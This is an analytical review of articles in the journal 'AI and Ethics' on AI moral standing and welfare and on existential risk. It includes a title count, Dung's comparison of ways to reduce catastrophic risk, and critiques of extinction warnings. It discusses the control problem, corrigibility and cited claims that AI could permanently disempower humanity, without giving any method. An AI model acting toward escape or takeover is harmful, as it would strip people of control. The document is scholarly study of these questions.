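*AI and Ethics* had published work on the subject since its first year. In *Moral consideration of nonhumans in the ethics of artificial intelligence* (2021), Owe and Baum found that AI ethics paid limited and inconsistent attention to animals, ecosystems and AI itself. They argued that nonhumans merit consideration for their own sake, but didn't say which ones. Sebo and Long argue for extending moral consideration to some AI systems by 2030.

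In *What would qualify an artificial intelligence for moral standing?* (2023), Ladak takes up a question that Sebo and Long set aside. Ladak reviews nine proposed criteria and concludes that some AI systems without sentience might qualify, for example if they have sufficiently complex preferences and goals. Sebo and Long, who focus on how likely AI is to be conscious, cite the paper as a review of alternatives to consciousness.

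Ladak returned to the topic with Wilks and Loughnan in *Why AI might not gain moral standing* (2026). As the title suggests, AI might deserve recognition and still not get it. Sebo and Long feared the same because of how people have treated animals, which is partly why they wanted preparations to begin early.

### What followed

*When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) cites the one-in-a-thousand threshold in a framework for deciding which protections an AI system should get.

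Long, Sebo and colleagues (2024) took up the argument again in *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*. They argued that there is a "realistic possibility" that some AI systems will be conscious or robustly agentic in the near future, and that AI companies have a responsibility to act. The report's ten authors included Birch, Chalmers and Kyle Fish, who worked at Anthropic. The report was aimed more directly at companies than the 2023 paper, which had assigned general duties to companies, governments and academics. It also treated agency, alongside consciousness, as a possible basis for moral standing.

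Companies were already showing some interest. According to *It's time to take AI welfare seriously*, Transformer's news article on the report, Google DeepMind had advertised for a researcher to work on questions including machine consciousness, and the report's acknowledgements named two OpenAI employees.

Anthropic has since gone beyond research by including a welfare assessment in the documentation for Claude Opus 4 and letting some models end persistently abusive conversations, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The second measure is close to what Sebo and Long had in mind, because the company loses little by it if the models feel nothing. Governments have done much less. MINT Lab found almost no mention of digital minds in major policy documents on AI, and some US states have moved to ban legal personhood for AI.

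## How often does the journal carry work on existential risk, and what does that work say?

Existential risk is a rare subject in *AI and Ethics*. Of 675 titles from 2021 to early 2026, six (just under 1%) mention existential or catastrophic risk, extinction or superintelligence. All six papers date from 2024 or later, and they differ on whether the danger deserves attention at all.

### Counting the titles

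The count uses two rules and leaves out corrections. The narrow rule covers titles containing "existential risk", "catastrophic risk", "extinction", "superintelligence" or a close variant. The broad rule adds titles about artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks), long-term risk, alignment, corrigibility (how far an AI system allows people to correct it or switch it off) and the control problem (how people could stay in charge of AI more capable than themselves). A title about "aligning" AI with human values counts as alignment, but one about a law enforcement project named ALIGNER does not.

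The titles come from dblp (for 2022, *AI and Ethics, Volume 2*), except those for one 2023 issue, which come from KB, the national library of the Netherlands. The table's broad column includes the narrow matches.

| Year | Part of the year covered | Items | Narrow | Broad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | All four issues | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| 2022 | All four issues | 77 | 0 | 0 |
| 2023 | Second issue only | 25 | 0 | 0 |
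| 2024 | All four issues | 123 | 2 | 6 |
| 2025 | February to August | 302 | 3 | 15 |
| 2026 | First 89 articles | 88 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | | 675 | 6 | 22 |

The narrow figures are too small to establish a trend. From 2024 on, 1.2% of the titles match, and at that rate a set of 162 titles, the number counted for 2021 to 2023, would have about a 15% chance of containing no matches. The broad figures are stronger evidence of a trend, because at their rate of 4.3% from 2024 on, the chance of finding no matches in 162 titles is below one in a thousand.

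But many of the broad matches have little to do with catastrophe. Nine of the sixteen extra titles are about alignment, which need not involve extreme risks. One is about making the choice of an AI system's values more democratic. Two of the AGI titles, *AGI and slavery* and *Should we develop AGI?*, discuss the treatment or suffering of the machines.

Matching by title also misses some papers that discuss existential risk. The founding editorial mentions the existential threat, and the paper on ethics boards covers extreme risks, but neither title matches. Ken Daley's *Two arguments against human-friendly AI* (2021), which questions one of the standard answers to the control problem, doesn't match either. The narrow rule misses a 2023 commentary on Stephen Hawking's "doomsday AI forecast" because its title uses none of the listed words.

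The dates in the table are issue dates, which can lag well behind the debate. The journal accepted Sætra and Danaher's *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks* (2023) in August 2023 but did not put it in an issue until February 2025. The table also lacks the end of 2025, most of 2026, and three issues of 2023, which include at least one broad match, Sven Nyholm's *A new control problem?*. A review by Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), *AI going rogue?*, would be a seventh narrow match, but it is article 152 of its volume and the list stops at 89. Researchr shows a review of human-AI alignment at number 193.

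Three of the six narrow matches are about ways to deal with existential risk. One criticises the idea, one studies how people perceive the risk, and Adriana Placani's *Superintelligent AI and meaning in life* (2026) addresses a different question. If the paper by Bareis and colleagues is included, two of the seven papers criticise the idea.

### Reducing the risk

The philosopher Leonard Dung compares possible responses in *Evaluating approaches for reducing catastrophic risks from AI*, from the April 2025 issue. Dung defines a catastrophe as at least 100 million human deaths or something similarly bad. This is well short of an existential risk, since 100 million deaths would leave almost 99% of humanity alive. Dung argues only that the risk, though contested, is likely enough to demand rigorous discussion of what societies could do about it.

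Dung considers five approaches:

- alignment research
- timelines research, which tries to forecast when very capable AI will arrive
- policy research
- halting or slowing AI research
- compute governance, which means controlling the computing power that developers need

The comparison uses four criteria: an approach's chance of success, the good it would do, how well it avoids harm, and its useful side effects. These criteria can conflict. For example, a worldwide halt might prevent a catastrophe, but governments might not agree to it, and it would delay useful applications along with dangerous ones.

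Dung finds that several approaches are available and that many complement one another, so nobody has to rely on just one. Some, but not all, also help with the harm AI does now. Rules that make companies test a system before release could catch discrimination as well as dangerous abilities, while better forecasts of when AGI will arrive would not help a job applicant rejected by a biased system.

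The first criterion is the weakest because there is no record of averted AI catastrophes to learn from, so any estimate of an approach's chance of success is an educated guess. People who weigh the four criteria differently will rank the approaches differently, and a reader who thinks the risk is negligible will not accept the starting point. Dung made a much bolder case for the danger in another journal, *AI & Society*, in 2024. As Bareis and colleagues note, he concludes there that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100 at the latest, perhaps by wiping it out.

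Other contributors take the danger seriously and propose solutions, but they do not agree that alignment is the solution. Kjell Jørgen Hole's *Tools with general AI and no existential risk* (2024) proposes avoiding the danger with general AI in the form of tools. Simon Friederich, in a 2024 paper that calls for "symbiosis, not alignment", warns that AGI that always tried to do what its operators wanted would give them catastrophic power. Daniel McKay's *Olympians* (2025) offers humanity itself as a solution to the control problem for superintelligence.

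Dung's point about present harms bears on a dispute that became much more intense in 2023. That year the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, called for a six-month pause in AI training. The Center for AI Safety then gathered signatures for a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The European Commission's president repeated the warning to the European Parliament in September. Critics replied that these warnings drew money, attention and regulation away from existing problems, such as the power of large technology companies and police use of AI against vulnerable groups.

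Sætra and Danaher submitted their six-page commentary on the dispute in June 2023, while this was going on. They accept that people will go on disagreeing about how likely and how serious each risk is, but they propose separating that question from the politics of risk, such as who gains when a danger gets attention. For example, an AI company may well profit from talk of all-powerful machines, but that does not show whether the machines would be dangerous. They argue that without a better discussion, societies could end up managing neither the short-term nor the long-term risks.

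The main difficulty with this is that legislatures have limited time, and a government that funds research on loss of control has less money to spend on discrimination. Bareis and colleagues argue that attention to one future always takes attention from another future or from a present problem. Dung's comparison suggests that the two goals conflict only partly, because some measures serve both. But governments will still have to choose between measures that serve only one, even if the debate becomes more courteous.

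### Warnings as a form of hype

The journal's August 2024 issue, *The Ethical Implications of AI Hype*, is its most concentrated criticism of exaggerated claims about AI. It has an editorial and nineteen papers, on subjects that include healthcare, criminal justice, autonomous weapons, mind-reading technology and Ai-Da, a robot artist. Two of the editorial's four signatories, Tania Duarte and Peter Smith, had also signed the 2021 statement on intellectual freedom. In one paper, Gina Helfrich rejects the term "frontier AI", the industry's name for its most advanced models. In another, Placani treats anthropomorphism, the habit of seeing human traits in machines, as both a form of hype and a fallacy.

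Only one title in the issue mentions existential risk. In *Talking existential risk into being*, Salla Westerstrand, Rauli Westerstrand and Jani Koskinen examine the argument that AGI is possible or even inevitable and could wipe out humanity if people fail to control it. Their method comes from the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that anyone who makes a serious assertion implicitly claims that it is true, that they mean it sincerely, and that it is right by norms the listeners could share. A listener can challenge any of these claims.

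Westerstrand and colleagues find problems with the extinction argument on all three counts. They fear that it will turn AI development into a strategic contest that serves the economic interests of a few. The method is useful because it covers more than the evidence. For example, it gives critics an orderly way to question the sincerity of a company director who warns of extinction while racing to build the technology.

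But insincere speakers can still be right. The warnings also come from people with very different interests. The signatories of the 2023 appeals include Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, but also Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible. Doubts about Altman's motives do not apply to them, and none of this shows whether people could keep control of AGI. That question falls under the first of the three tests, truth, where the dispute is about technology and Habermas's theory offers little help.

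In *Are the robots taking over?*, from the June 2025 issue, Airlie Hilliard, Emre Kazim and Stephan Ledain discuss positive and negative public views of AI and what drives them. They associate the negative views with job losses, bias and AI that does not fit human values, and think that people who hold them often overlook the benefits. The paper is useful for anyone who has to explain AI to a worried audience, but it mixes fears of very different severity, since losing a job to a machine is a serious harm but not an existential one. The origin of a fear also doesn't show whether it is justified, because people may dread AI because of films and still be right that it is dangerous.

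### What the wider literature assumes

On 27 September 2024, Bareis and colleagues searched Scopus and Web of Science for papers on AI and existential risk, catastrophic risk or human extinction, and on uncontrollable or "rogue" AI. From 233 results, they removed 45 duplicates, then excluded 78 papers after checking the abstracts and another 29 on closer reading. At least two of the three authors read each of the remaining 81 papers. They looked at how the papers define AI, how they handle time and probability, and which material and social conditions they consider.

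Many of the papers define AI by comparison with people, through the Turing test or through victories at games such as chess and Go. A considerable share go further and define dangerous AI by consciousness, sentience or self-awareness. One predicts that AI will develop motivations as it becomes aware of its "own mortality". Bareis and colleagues object that the authors tend to take such states for granted without showing how better algorithms would produce them. (Sebo and Long, who argue from a one-in-a-thousand chance of consciousness, do not make that mistake.)

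This criticism is fair to the papers it describes, but the case for existential risk does not depend on machines being conscious. The reviewers themselves quote an earlier paper in which Dung defines the relevant systems by their superiority in areas such as planning, persuasion, hacking and science, and a system could meet that definition and be dangerous without being conscious.

The reviewers found that calculations of time and probability were very common. Several papers cite a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2061, taken from a survey of experts. Another paper gives a 5% chance of AGI within a few years. The reviewers think such figures make guesses look objective and turn the people who offer them into "experts". They are equally wary of stories in which superintelligence arrives suddenly, because these suggest humanity has only a short time to act.

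Some of the estimates are surely more precise than the evidence allows. But refusing to give a number does not reduce the uncertainty, and policymakers still have to judge likelihood when they set priorities. The reviewers acknowledge that risk assessment normally multiplies the size of a loss by its probability, but they doubt that this works for existential risks. They prefer to ask how plausible a future is, which is a vaguer judgement about likelihood.

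Their most important finding is that almost none of the papers discuss the chips, data, investment and political conditions on which AI development depends. Most treat AI as an independent agent whose abilities keep growing. One exception is the philosopher David Thorstad, who argues that growth in AI will run into physical limits and resource shortages. Another author, Leggett, compares runaway AI to a corporate market that already manipulates people for profit. AI has continued to improve quickly since the search, which weakens the argument that growth will slow, but not the complaint that most papers never examine the question.

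Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries" than to plausible ones that policymakers should prioritise. The phrase, from D. C. Brock, describes problems that would be welcome compared with the real ones. They also offer a checklist for judging claims about existential risk, which includes whether an author slides from discussing AI to discussing AGI, and whether the author or their employer has an interest in drawing attention to AI.

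The checklist is useful, but the conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. Bareis and colleagues say early on that nobody can prove or disprove these futures. Gaps in 81 papers show that many authors argued badly, but the danger could still be large or small. The reviewers also write "many papers" and "almost no contribution" where counts would have been more informative, though others could do the counting from the published list of papers. Their account of the politics is also unreliable in places. They credit the investor Marc Andreessen, among others, with helping to move existential risk to the centre of US policymaking, but he is one of the best-known opponents of the idea.

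The reviewers used Scopus and Web of Science as a guarantee of quality, then found that critical voices "seem to publish elsewhere", and they accept that this limits the study. Neither database covers *AI and Ethics*, the journal that published the review, so the search could not have found any of its papers. That excludes the critique by Westerstrand and colleagues. It also excludes Dung's comparison, which considers compute governance, a response aimed at the infrastructure that the reviewers say the literature ignores.
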